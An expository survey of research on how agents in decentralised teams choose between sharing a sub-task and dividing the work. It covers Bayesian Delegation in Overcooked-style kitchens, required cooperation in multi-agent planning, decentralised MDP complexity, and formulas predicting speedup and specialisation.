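# Working Jointly or Dividing the Work: How Agents in Decentralised Teams Decide

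## The choice between one shared sub-task and several separate ones

In a decentralised team, agents work towards the same result, but each chooses its own actions and none assigns work to the others. The agents may be people, robots or computer programs. Each agent therefore has to keep deciding whether to help a teammate with its current task or do another task that also needs doing. Researchers in planning, robotics and psychology have studied this decision, often with cooking as the test case.

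Whether two cooks making a salad should share a sub-task or take separate ones depends on their kitchen. The salad needs chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on one plate. In an ordinary kitchen, one cook can chop the tomato while the other chops the lettuce, which takes about half as long as one cook chopping both. But if only one cook can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, neither can chop a tomato alone. They have to work on that sub-task together, with one leaving a tomato where the other can pick it up. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce Bayesian Delegation, an algorithm with which an agent infers what its teammates are working on and chooses its own work to fit.

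The goal is the same in both kitchens, but the right way of working depends on what each cook can reach. The cooks also have to keep out of each other's way in both kitchens, which is a smaller but constant problem.

### Sub-tasks, allocations and plans

A sub-task is a step of the overall task with conditions for starting it and a condition that marks it as finished. Chopping the tomato can start once there is an unchopped tomato and a knife, and it is finished when the tomato is chopped. An allocation is a complete statement of which agent is working on which sub-task. Call the cooks *i* and *j*, and suppose that two sub-tasks are open, chopping the tomato (τ₁) and chopping the lettuce (τ₂). There are four allocations:

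- *i*: τ₁, *j*: τ₂
- *i*: τ₂, *j*: τ₁
- *i*: τ₁, *j*: τ₁
- *i*: τ₂, *j*: τ₂

Cooks on different sub-tasks carry out separate plans in parallel. Cooks on the same sub-task follow a joint plan, a single plan that sets the actions of both. For example, *i* brings the tomato to the counter, and *j* takes it from there to the knife. Two cooks who each set out to chop the same tomato alone are duplicating work rather than following a joint plan. Planning researchers had already built methods for repairing such clashes, but the ones that Wang and colleagues cite all rely on a central planner.

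With *m* open sub-tasks and *n* agents there are *mⁿ* possible allocations, so three cooks with three open sub-tasks have 27. Some earlier work on teams without a leader reduced this number by excluding allocations in which agents share a sub-task. In spatial task allocation problems, each sub-task has its own location, and an agent goes there to do it. These models cannot represent two agents working on the same sub-task, so they leave out the choice between sharing and dividing the work.

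### The formal model

Wang and colleagues described their kitchens as a multi-agent Markov decision process with sub-tasks. A Markov decision process is a standard way of writing down choices over time. At each step the world is in some state, an action moves it to another state with some probability, and a reward depends on the state and the action. What happens next depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how that state came about. Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, set out the version for several agents who share one utility function. The kitchen model adds sub-tasks to it, which gives seven components:

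⟨*n*, *S*, *A*₁…*A*ₙ, *T*, *R*, γ, 𝒯⟩

- *n* is the number of agents.
- *S* is the set of states. A state *s* lists every agent and object with its type, its location and, for food, whether it is chopped.
- *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to agent *i*. A joint action **a** = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) contains one action from each agent.
- *T*(*s*, **a**, *s*′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state *s* into state *s*′.
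- *R*(*s*, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives.
- 𝒯 is the partially ordered set of sub-tasks.

A policy πᵢ(*s*) gives agent *i* an action in every state, and each agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted reward E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, **a**ₜ)]. The reward *R* has no index *i* because all the agents share it. A cook earns nothing extra for chopping the tomato personally, so the cooks have no conflict of interest, and any trouble they have must have another cause.

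"Partially ordered" means that some sub-tasks have to wait for others while the rest can come in any order. Agents must fill a plate before delivering it, but they can chop the tomato and the lettuce in either order. All the sub-tasks in the kitchens have the form Merge(X, Y), which means bringing X and Y to the same place. For example, chopping a tomato is Merge(Tomato.unchopped, Knife). The notation doesn't specify which agent does the merging, by what route, or, if both things can move, where they meet.

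*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, explains how the set of sub-tasks 𝒯 is derived mechanically from the recipe. The team writes each recipe in STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, as a starting state, a goal state and a list of possible steps with their start and finish conditions. They then build a graph whose nodes are states of the objects and whose edges are valid steps. A breadth-first search finds the nearest state in which the dish is complete, and every step on any shortest path to it goes into 𝒯. The sub-tasks matter in practice because the reward alone gives an agent very little guidance until the dish is nearly done. When the team tried to optimise whole recipes end to end without sub-tasks, using methods such as Q-learning, they never succeeded within their computing budget.

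The model makes strong assumptions. Every agent sees the whole state at every step, but not another agent's policy or anything else internal to it. The agents also exchange no messages before or during the task. So cook *j* can see that cook *i* is standing by the counter with a tomato, but not whether *i* means to carry it round to the knife or leave it there for *j*. A less obvious assumption is that the agents are given the recipe along with the kitchen, so they never have to work out what needs doing, only who will do it and when.

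The ban on messages is best read as a way to isolate what agents can manage from observation alone. It looks the least natural of these assumptions, since two people in a kitchen would talk. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, where communicating takes time away from pushing. Even robots that can talk need a way to decide what to do between exchanges. Wang and colleagues list the lack of any channel for resolving conflicts as a risk of their own method.

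### Agreeing on one of several good plans

The cooks want the same thing and see the same things. A single planner in control of both could treat each pair of moves as one action and solve the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. Each cook has five possible moves (north, south, east, west or stay), so there are 25 pairs. Each cook could also run the same calculation privately and then carry out its own half of the answer. This works without messages if there is exactly one best joint policy.

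There are usually several optimal plans. Suppose the cooks stand equally far from both vegetables. Then "*i* takes the tomato, *j* takes the lettuce" and "*i* takes the lettuce, *j* takes the tomato" finish at the same moment, so both are optimal. If each cook breaks the tie by tossing a coin, half the time they reach for the same vegetable because they are following different optimal plans. More computation wouldn't help, since each cook's calculation was already correct. They lack a shared reason to pick one plan over the other.

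Boutilier discussed two remedies. The designer can impose a convention, or social law, such as "the agent with the lower number takes the tomato", or the agents can learn to coordinate. Either can work locally, at the level of individual states, so the cooks need a rule only for when their best joint actions diverge, not for the whole evening. Both remedies are weaker when a partner is new, because a convention helps only if both cooks already have it, and learning takes time, during which the cooks can make mistakes.

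Agents sometimes do better to avoid a coordination problem than to try to solve it. In Boutilier's later paper, *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (1999), agents use expected value to decide whether to engage such a problem or avoid it. As an invented example, if a clash delays the cooks by six steps and happens half the time, the expected loss is three steps. A plan that is two steps slower but requires no guessing is then better, although a central planner would never choose it.

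The decision between sharing and dividing is a problem of agreement in this sense. Cook *i* may believe that the two of them are chopping the tomato together, and so put it down on the counter and wait, while cook *j* believes that *i* is handling the tomato and goes off to deal with the lettuce. Either plan would have worked if both cooks had followed it, but because they follow different plans, the tomato stays on the counter. The cooks also need to agree on the order of the steps. Once both vegetables are chopped, they can combine them and then plate the mixture, plate the lettuce and add the tomato, or plate the tomato and add the lettuce. All three orders produce the same salad, but both cooks have to follow the same one.

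Wang and colleagues note that a team will coordinate easily if every agent picks the same allocation of sub-tasks. Their agents cannot confer, so each one keeps a probability for every allocation, including those in which agents share a sub-task, and updates these probabilities as it watches the others.

### When agents see only part of the state

The claim that agreement is the hard part, and computation the easier one, depends on everybody seeing everything. Without that, computing a good joint policy becomes very hard in its own right. In a fuller paper under the same title as the earlier one, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues compared the cases. For one agent that sees the whole state, the planning problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent that sees only part of the state it is PSPACE-complete,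 and probably out of reach of polynomial algorithms. For two agents that each see a part, it is NEXP-complete, and here the matter is not in doubt: no polynomial algorithm exists. If the complexity classes EXP and NEXP differ, as complexity theorists believe, the worst case takes more than exponential time. (The completeness results are for tasks with fewer time steps than states.)

The two-agent result holds even if the agents' combined views would reveal the state exactly, a case the earlier paper had established only for three or more agents. The difficulty is that each agent must act on its own history of observations, and its actions have to fit with those of a partner whose observations it does not know.

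The proof frames this as a tiling puzzle. Each agent is given one position on a huge board and must say which tile belongs there. Neither agent knows the other's position, but if the two positions are neighbours, the tiles must match. The agents can be certain of avoiding a penalty only if they have worked out one consistent tiling of the entire board in advance.

This does not apply to the cooks in the fully visible kitchens. In a short conference abstract, Wang and colleagues called their setting a decentralised Markov decision process, Bernstein's term for cases where the agents' partial views jointly reveal the state, but their longer paper states explicitly that each agent sees the whole state. Even then, the problem can still be hard to solve, because "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of states, and that number multiplies with each added cook or tomato.

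In newer kitchen environments, not every agent knows the recipe. CoGrid's *Overcooked V2*, a set of seven environments from 2025 work by Gessler and colleagues, selects a hidden recipe at the start of each episode. One agent can read it from a nearby indicator, but the other has to infer it from communication or its partner's actions, so it may not know which sub-tasks exist or who should take them.

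### The test kitchens and recipes

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on three recipes in three grid kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. At each time step, all the agents simultaneously move one square in any of four directions or stay put. An agent that tries to move into a counter or another agent stays where it is. Agents pick up an object by moving into it, put it down by moving into a counter, and chop food by carrying it to a knife station. They can hold only one object at a time and can pass objects to each other only by putting them on a counter. A run ends when the agents bring the finished dish to a marked delivery square or after 100 time steps, and the aim is to take as few steps as possible.

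Food, plates and other movable objects start in the same places in all three kitchens. Only the counters differ:

- In **Open-Divider**, agents can walk between the two sides of the room.
- In **Partial-Divider**, the way across is a narrow bottleneck. Agents can go through it or pass objects over the counter.
- In **Full-Divider**, the counter closes off the room completely and each agent stays in its own half.

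In a cognitive science conference version of *Too many cooks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe joint work as helpful but unnecessary in Partial-Divider, and say that all of the sub-tasks in Full-Divider require it. Their journal article makes the weaker claim that no agent in Full-Divider can perform all the sub-tasks alone.

The recipes differ in how much they leave to divide.

| Recipe | Finished dish | Sub-tasks |
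|---|---|---|
| Tomato | Chopped tomato on a plate | 3: chop, plate, deliver |
| Tomato+Lettuce | Chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on separate plates | 6: chop, plate and deliver each food |
| Salad | Chopped tomato and chopped lettuce on one plate | 5: chop tomato, chop lettuce, combine, plate, deliver |

In Tomato, each step works on the product of the one before, so a second cook never has a separate sub-task to take and can only help or stay out of the way. Tomato+Lettuce consists of two such sequences that never have to meet, so it naturally suits separate plans wherever the counters allow them. Salad has one sub-task fewer than Tomato+Lettuce but requires more agreement, because the two foods have to come together on a single plate and can do so in three orders. In theory, the hardest pairing is Salad in Full-Divider, where neither cook can finish the dish alone and both must settle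 on the same order without communicating.

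## Finding the sub-tasks that one agent cannot finish alone

A team may use several agents because no single agent could complete the task, or because one agent would take too long. In an open kitchen, one cook could eventually make the salad alone, but in Full-Divider, with its closed counter, one cook working alone never could. When one agent can finish a sub-task alone, a second can either help or do something else, but when no agent can, they must share the sub-task or leave it undone.

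### Required cooperation

Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016) define this difference in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-Agent Planning*. They write a planning problem as ⟨*V*, Φ, *I*, *G*⟩, where *V* is the set of variables that describe the world, Φ is the set of agents with their actions, *I* is the starting state and *G* is the goal.

- The problem is *k*-agent solvable if some group of *k* agents from Φ can get from *I* to *G* without the rest.
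- It has required cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable.
- It is minimally *k*-agent solvable if *k* agents can solve it and *k* − 1 cannot.

A sub-task requires cooperation when no agent can finish it alone. If one cook can reach everything and the other can reach only the plates, the salad does not require cooperation, even though the second cook cannot make it alone.

The definition of required cooperation applies to a whole task, but a cook choosing what to do next needs to know whether one sub-task requires cooperation. The cook can find out by treating the sub-task's finish condition as the goal, and the answer may differ from the one for the whole task. If a package has to travel by plane and then by truck, the delivery requires cooperation, but the flight and the drive are separate sub-tasks with one agent each. So a task that requires cooperation does not always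 need a joint plan. Chopping a tomato is a single sub-task even when the tomato has to cross a closed counter, so in that case the cooks have to share it.

Testing for required cooperation is PSPACE-complete, even when the team is already known to be able to solve the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof takes any planning problem for an agent A and adds a helper B with just one action. That action achieves the goal, but only after A has taken one easy step, which is available from the start. The two agents can therefore always succeed together, and they need each other only if A cannot reach the goal alone. Deciding whether A can do so is the original planning problem, which is already PSPACE-complete.

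This is the worst case across everything the planning language can express. In a single small kitchen, a direct search for a route from the tomato to the knife shows whether one agent can finish alone. For tasks of moderate size, *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a logic solver, which it applies to a grid game where agents must reach exits past laser beams. A beam kills an agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can stand in it to let others pass. Molinghen and colleagues translated each layout into a logical formula to find out whether the team could win within a set number of steps without anyone blocking a beam for a teammate. If the team can win only with such help, the layout requires cooperation.

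Whether a layout requires help depends on the step limit. A layout that requires help within 20 steps might not require it within 40, because a lone agent's plan only counts if it finishes within the limit.

Molinghen and colleagues then trained agents with five learning algorithms and tested them on unseen layouts. Where agents could succeed without helping each other, training on 500 layouts rather than one raised the share of agents reaching an exit from 31% to 81%, and whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of runs. Where the layout required help, at most 29% of agents reached an exit, and whole teams succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs. Agents earned a reward for their own exits but nothing for blocking a beam. A test that mixed the two kinds of layout would have hidden most of this gap. Scores can mislead in the same way where cooperation is optional. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) reports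 that human-AI teams may earn high rewards even when teammates rely little on each other.

### A burglary that takes two

Identical agents can need each other even when no single action takes two of them at once. Zhang and colleagues show this with the example of a burglary. A diamond is in room 1, and the burglars want it in room 2. Taking it triggers a security system that locks the door between the rooms. The switch that reopens the door is in room 2, so one burglar must be there while another takes the diamond.

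A lone burglar has to be in room 1 to take the diamond, and then cannot get to the switch. Two burglars can manage it by taking turns:

1. Burglar A walks into room 2.
2. Burglar B takes the diamond, and the door locks.
3. A presses the switch, and the door opens.
4. B walks into room 2 and puts the diamond down.

No step requires both burglars at the same moment, and they could swap roles. In the version by Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), a preprint of the same analysis, they even start in the same room. One burglar has to be in a place where the other cannot be at that moment.

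### Why identical agents may need each other

Zhang and colleagues identify two possible causes of required cooperation among identical agents. One is a state space that an agent cannot traverse freely, because some changes are irreversible. A robot may have every skill a job needs but too little battery charge, with no way to recharge. In an example from Zhang and Kambhampati's preprint, two packages wait at *a*, one for *b* and one for *c*, and the roads from *a* to both places are one-way. A truck that has driven to *b* can't come back to serve *c*, but two identical trucks can take one package each.

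The burglary illustrates the other cause, a causal loop. The burglar's position depends on the door, because nobody can walk through a locked door. The door's state in turn depends on the burglar's position, because taking the diamond and pressing the switch must each happen in a particular room.

A causal graph makes both ideas exact. Its nodes are the variables of the problem. An arrow *v* → *v*′ means that some action changes *v*′ and needs *v* to hold a certain value meanwhile. A plain line between two variables means that some action changes both. In the burglary, arrows run from the door to the burglar's position and from the position to the door and the diamond, and a plain line joins the door and the diamond, since taking the diamond changes both. A causal loop is a closed path that follows one or more arrows forwards and may also use plain lines in either direction. The graph is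 traversable if each group of variables joined by plain lines can get from any state to any other when the variables with arrows into the group can change freely. The burglary's graph is traversable because the door and the diamond could take any combination of values if the burglar could be in either room at will. The job therefore needs two agents only because of the loop.

Zhang and colleagues proved that there are no other causes. If a solvable problem with identical agents has a traversable graph and no causal loops, any one of the agents can solve it alone. Without loops, the variables fall into levels, with arrows running only downwards. The top level has nothing above it to constrain it, so an agent can give the top variables any values. To change the next level down, the agent may need to set the top variables to particular values in a particular order, which it can do without disturbing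 the variables below. Once the lower level is right, the agent gives the top variables their final values. The same argument applies to the remaining levels.

A task can have one of the two causes and still need only one agent. If the only package goes to *b*, a single truck can deliver it even though the road is one-way. A robot whose battery drains can finish a job if it starts with enough charge. Checking for the two causes can therefore show that one agent is enough, but it cannot prove that the task needs two.

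Loops can also give an upper bound on the number of agents needed. In the burglary, the loop runs through the burglar's position, which has two possible values. With a burglar in each room, nobody has to get through a locked door to reach the switch, so two are enough. If the loops involve several variables, the bound is the product of the numbers of values they can take. This holds under some conditions on the graph, and only if the agents can choose their starting states. The bound equals the minimum in the burglary, but Zhang and colleagues left open how close the two are in general.

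### Agents that differ in reach, equipment or skills

Agents can also need each other simply because they are not identical. They may differ in reach, as when each truck can visit only some locations, or in equipment, as when one rover carries a camera and another an instrument for analysing rock. They may also differ in skills, as when one agent can fly and another, such as a truck, can't.

A difference between agents does not by itself create a need for cooperation, since a package that stays within one city never needs the plane. Even when a job does need two agents, a difference between them may not be the reason. Zhang and Kambhampati imagine that the two trucks on the one-way roads use different fuels, but the job would take two trucks even if they used the same fuel.

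Whether a sub-task requires cooperation also depends on what counts as one agent. Zhang and colleagues are not quite consistent about the problems from a 2015 planning competition. In their introduction, they say that most of the problem sets need several agents only for speed, but they later find that many planning benchmarks require cooperation when each truck and plane counts as an agent. If a dispatcher with a truck and a plane counts as one agent, the same delivery requires no cooperation. *MAWAM* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, defines a robot with two arms as one agent in advance.

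When a task needs several agents only because the agents differ, a planner can first solve it for a single imaginary agent. Zhang and colleagues define this "transformer agent" as one that can turn into any member of the team, one at a time. Their planner finds a plan for it and then divides the plan among the real agents. Where the imaginary agent turns from a plane into a truck at an airport, the real plane unloads the package and the real truck picks it up. This works if the members' state spaces connect, so that the plane and the truck can meet at that airport. On a set of larger problems, the planner solved 51, while a strong competitor solved 41. In one problem with six agents, it had to handle 9,152 possible actions instead of 54,912. Its plans for the competition problems were somewhat worse.

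### Hand-offs and simultaneous actions

In the Full-Divider kitchen, the cooks have the same skills but can reach different areas, so they pass items over the counter. Wang and colleagues found that agents that cannot represent a shared sub-task fail in this kitchen. The hand-off does not need precise timing, because the tomato can lie on the counter for one step or for ten. The cook on the knife's side is free to do other things until the tomato is on the counter, and the cook who put it there is free afterwards.

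Lifting a heavy object allows no such slack. In *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions*, Boutilier and Brafman (2011) describe two agents who move a large set of blocks to another room by putting them on a table and each lifting one side. If one side goes up alone, the blocks fall off, so lifting one side after the other fails, however short the gap. In the other room, it may be best for only one agent to drop its side, so that all the blocks slide off at once. Whether tipping the table helps therefore depends on when it happens and what the partner is doing at that moment.

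Boutilier and Brafman add a list to the description of an action, stating which other actions must or must not happen at the same time for it to have its effect. For example, lifting one side of a table raises it if another agent lifts the other side, and spills the blocks on it if nobody does. Their planner needs no explicit clock, but it assumes a central controller and some way to keep the agents synchronised. A decentralised team has no such controller and may be unable to synchronise its agents.

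*MAWAM* similarly sorts robot tasks by which improvement to a single robot would make a partner unnecessary. If a longer reach would be enough, the cause is spatial and the task calls for a transfer or handover. If the robot would need more strength, more joints or more simultaneous points of contact, the cause is its physical capability. *CoHuB* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, includes both kinds. In one task, a robot passes a bottle to its partner, which puts it in place. In another, two robots lift a large picture frame together, align it and hang it on a peg. Handing over a bottle takes closer coordination than leaving a tomato on a counter, because the giver can't let go until the receiver has a grip.

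The analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers only actions that happen one after another. They note that allowing simultaneous actions can only add cases in which agents need each other.

### Needs that show only during the task

So far the agents have known what the task demands, but in practice they may have to work it out. *GroundAct* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, contains instructions that don't mention cooperation, such as moving a heavy box to a workshop. In one example the box weighs 40 units and a single agent can lift 25, so the agents have to compare the two numbers and conclude that they need to cooperate.

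In *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents aren't told how many of them an object needs. Some categories of object in the simulated homes need two agents and others need one, but the two kinds look the same, so an agent has to try picking one up to find out. A failed attempt shows that the object needs two agents only if the agent was within reach and otherwise able to try, because an agent that is too far away would fail with any object. The result applies to every object of that category for the rest of the episode, but the agent's partner doesn't know this until it receives a message. When two agents pick up an object together, neither can carry anything else until they release it.

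The planning method treats an untested object as one that a single agent can carry, and revises the plan if the attempt fails. This loses little time when a failed grasp takes only a few steps, but it would be a poor policy for a table full of blocks. Pairs using the method completed 99.3% of the tasks that needed both agents in a simulator that describes rooms in symbols, but only 58.3% in one where the agents work from local camera views.

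### When a partner's abilities are unknown

Whether a sub-task needs two agents also depends on what the partner can do. Suppose a person keeps leaving the bulky objects to a household robot. The person may be unable to lift them or may just prefer other chores, and the robot should plan differently in each case. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating what a partner can do in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent works with partners it has neither trained with nor agreed a plan with.

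They describe the partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, *c* ∈ {0, 1}ᴰ, such as picking things up in the kitchen. If the partner attempts something without the necessary ability, nothing happens. The list stays the same from task to task, so the agent can reuse what it has learned. After each task, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 candidate lists of abilities at random.
2. For each candidate, it plans how the two of them would have done the task if the partner had exactly those abilities.
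3. It keeps the candidates whose planned run comes close enough to the run it observed.
4. For each ability, it calculates the share of all the candidates kept so far that include it, and credits the partner with the ability if the share is above a threshold.

The agent then uses this estimate to make a joint plan for the next task, and carries out only its own part. The estimate comes from an approximate form of Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities using evidence. The agent compares simulated and observed runs instead of calculating exactly how likely the observed run would be under each candidate.

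The method generously assumes that the partner knows what both of them can do and can overrule the agent when its intended action conflicts with the partner's plan. The agent therefore learns from runs that the partner has already corrected. The cooks in Wang and colleagues' kitchens cannot correct each other in this way.

Tisnikar and colleagues first tested the method on tidying a simulated five-room home, with 20 abilities and two simulated partners. Within five tasks, each partner's estimated list of abilities was almost identical to the true one. At the start, the partner had to correct about 75% of actions. That share fell below 5% for a partner who could handle objects only in the bathroom and kitchen, and below 30% for one who could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. A simpler agent, which assumed its partner had only the abilities it had seen the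 partner use, learned more slowly.

Results were more mixed in the cooking game, which had ten abilities and three types of partner, for example one who could not handle vegetables. The estimates improved, ending at a distance of 0.18 to 0.2 from the true list, where zero is a perfect match, and the agent assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions. But the rate of corrections hardly changed for two of the three types and fell only modestly for the third. In the home, action costs ranked the possible plans clearly, while a dish in the cooking game has many equally good plans. An agent that knows what its partner can do can rule out some of these, but it still cannot tell which of the rest the partner will follow, which is Boutilier's problem of several optimal plans.

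The inference was even harder with human players. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds with a computer assistant, and the researchers applied their method to the recordings afterwards. People rarely played close to the single run the planner predicted, so the method usually kept fewer than ten candidates per task and often could not update at all. A second version compares the observed run with up to 50 different plans for each candidate and keeps the candidate if any of those plans is close. This version reduced the error for the three types from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27.

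That is a clear improvement, though still worse than with simulated partners. The participants' limits were also rules set by the game and listed on the screen, not real inabilities. Because the analysis used recordings, it could not test whether a person would find the better-informed agent easier to work with.

### Coupling and the cost of planning

The method by Tisnikar and colleagues is for pairs, because the computation needed for its joint planning grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *From One to Many* (2008), Brafman and Domshlak had already shown how to plan with computation that grows exponentially with how tightly the agents are coupled, but only polynomially with the number of agents.

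One approach divides each agent's actions into internal ones, which neither affect nor depend on other agents, and public ones. Driving is internal to a truck, while loading a package is public if another vehicle could load it at the same place. Each public action in an agent's plan is a coordination point. The algorithm searches for a consistent schedule of public actions and checks that each agent can fill the gaps between them with internal actions. It starts by allowing every agent one coordination point and raises the limit only when it finds no plan.

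Two numbers measure the coupling. The number of coordination points that the busiest agent needs, in whichever plan keeps that number lowest, is δ. The other, ω, is the tree-width of a graph that links two agents if one affects the other or both affect a third. It is 1 if the links form a chain, however long, and grows with the team if everyone affects everyone. The worst-case cost is roughly

*f*(*I*) · exp(δ) + exp(δω)

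where *I* is the cost of planning for one agent alone and *f* allows for the extra work of fitting in its public actions. With δ and ω fixed, adding agents raises the cost only polynomially.

The result assumes that the planner has complete information and that actions have predictable effects. It also helps little if planning for one agent is about as hard as planning for the whole team. Hand-offs add coordination points, and actions that agents must carry out together can also add links to the graph. Trucks on a large map mostly perform internal actions, so planning for a big fleet may still be manageable. Cooks in a small kitchen can't walk through each other, so even a step across the floor may be public, and planning for three cooks at a narrow gap could be harder than planning for a much larger fleet of trucks.

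## Estimating how much time dividing the work would save

If one agent could finish a task alone, dividing the work is useful only if it saves time. Speedup is the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs, so a team that finishes in half the time has a speedup of 2. Speedup is undefined for tasks that require cooperation, because a lone agent never finishes them. A cook deciding whether to start on the lettuce needs at least a rough estimate of the speedup.

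### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits how much time extra processors can save. Suppose one agent needs one unit of time for a job, and a share *p* of the job can be divided. If *n* agents split that share evenly, it takes them *p*/*n*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, however many agents there are. The speedup is therefore

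*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

For five agents, the results are:

| Divisible share *p* | Time for five agents | Speedup | Limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/(1 − *p*), because *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero as the team grows. Dive into Systems' *Parallel Performance Basics* illustrates the law with a program that takes 10 seconds on one processor core and is 90% parallelizable. One second of the work is serial, so the program would still take 1.09 seconds on 100 cores.

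The law assumes that the divisible share splits evenly among any number of agents, which small tasks rarely allow. Suppose the five sub-tasks of the Salad recipe take equally long and the cooks combine the vegetables before plating them. Only the two chopping sub-tasks can happen at the same time, so *p* is 0.4 and two cooks have a speedup of 1.25. The formula gives about 1.36 for three cooks, but the speedup would stay at 1.25 because there are only two chopping sub-tasks to share.

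The divisible share also depends on how much food the cooks have to make. A single order of the Tomato recipe leaves nothing to divide, but with ten orders, two cooks can make five each, and *p* is close to 1 if they have enough knives and plates.

### Adding shared tools and narrow passages

Amdahl's formula has no term for a shortage of knives. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, adapt it to agents that share space and tools. Their test case is Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents deliver soups as quickly as they can. The agents might each make whole soups, which the researchers call a generalist team. Or one agent might put the onions in the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves, which makes them specialists. The formula estimates how much faster the work would go if a further agent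 also made whole soups:

1. Give each sub-task *i* a fraction *f*(*i*) of the total time. This is the length of the path it requires divided by the length of all the paths, with cooking counted as ten time steps.
2. Find the capacity *B*ᵢ of each sub-task, meaning how many agents can do it at once. Scarce tools or narrow passages may set this limit, and the tighter one counts.
3. Calculate how much the *N*th agent speeds up each sub-task: *s*ᵢ = min(*N*, *B*ᵢ) / min(*N* − 1, *B*ᵢ).
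4. Combine the sub-tasks: *S* = 1 / Σᵢ (*f*(*i*)/*s*ᵢ).

Suppose that cooking takes half the time and the cooks never get in each other's way. With two pots, the second cook doubles the speed of every sub-task, so *S* = 1/(0.5/2 + 0.5/2) = 2. With one pot, the second cook can't speed up the cooking, so *S* = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or about 1.33. Amdahl's law gives the same value for two agents and *p* = 0.5, but the adapted formula calculates it from the number of pots, so nobody has to guess *p*.

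For larger teams, *S* is the gain from adding the last agent, and it is only an approximation if the same time fractions are used for every team size. In the one-pot kitchen, the formula with fixed fractions gives a gain of 1.2 from adding a third cook to the pair. But the pair has already halved the time for everything except cooking, so cooking now takes two thirds of their time and the real gain would be 1.125.

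A more serious gap concerns narrow passages. For tools, capacity is a count, so two welding stations allow two agents to weld at once. For space, Mieczkowski and colleagues use edge betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest paths between points in the kitchen run through a given step from one square to the next. They add up these values along the path that a sub-task requires. A high total means a congested path, so if the totals went straight into the formula as capacities, the most congested paths would be treated as having room for the most agents.

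The first version of the paper, from March 2025, does not explain the conversion in its main text or appendix. It describes totals of 0.8 or more as constrained, which suggests a cut-off beyond which only one agent can pass at a time. This reading is uncertain because the average betweenness values in the appendix run from about 2.1 to 5.4, so nearly every path would count as constrained unless the cut-off uses a different scale. Anyone applying the formula to a new kitchen would have to choose a conversion first.

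### Tests in simulated kitchens

Mieczkowski and colleagues expected agents to specialise more where the formula predicts little gain from making whole soups in parallel. They tested this in 3,200 kitchens, using 14 floor plans, five recipes and different numbers and positions of workstations. In each kitchen, two agents trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, and practised only with each other. The researchers repeated the training five times per kitchen and kept the run with the highest reward.

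They measured specialisation by comparing how often each agent performed each of seven actions, such as picking up an onion or serving soup. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two agents' action frequencies and *M* is their average, the score is

JSD = ½ D(*P*₁‖*M*) + ½ D(*P*₂‖*M*)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The score, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both agents perform the actions in the same proportions and 1 if they have no action in common.

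As expected, specialisation tended to fall as predicted parallelizability rose, with a moderate correlation of −0.486. Among the workstations, the number of pots mattered most. Average specialisation was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, while extra bowls and serving stations made little difference. Specialisation also rose from 0.61 in the least congested kitchens to 0.86 in the most congested. Within single floor plans, the correlation ranged from −0.24 to −0.70 and was not statistically significant in three of the 14.

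The formula was less useful for predicting which kind of team would emerge. A classifier based on it labelled 74.2% of cases correctly, but about 75% of the runs were specialist anyway, so calling every pair specialist would have done about as well. (The classifier did at least identify many of the generalists, which that rule would always miss.)

Floor area may have obscured the result, since agents specialised more in larger kitchens even when the tools and bottlenecks were the same. A second experiment therefore used only 5-by-5 kitchens, with six layouts, one or two pots, four workstation arrangements and three recipes. The correlation strengthened to −0.667 and classification accuracy rose to 90.9%, this time well above the 58% that labelling every team specialist would achieve.

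The number of pots again had a large effect, with scores averaging 0.68 for one pot and 0.28 for two. The evidence for an effect of space was weaker, because only the layout with a long divider stood out, at 0.75, while the other five averaged between 0.30 and 0.40. The correlation was also calculated after averaging over the arrangements, which leaves only 36 combinations of layout, number of pots and recipe.

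In a third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the effect of a larger state space by adding empty space to a kitchen while leaving the best way of working unchanged. When agents making three-onion soup could explore the extra space, their average specialisation score rose from 0.31 in the smallest version to 0.75 in the largest, and their reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7.

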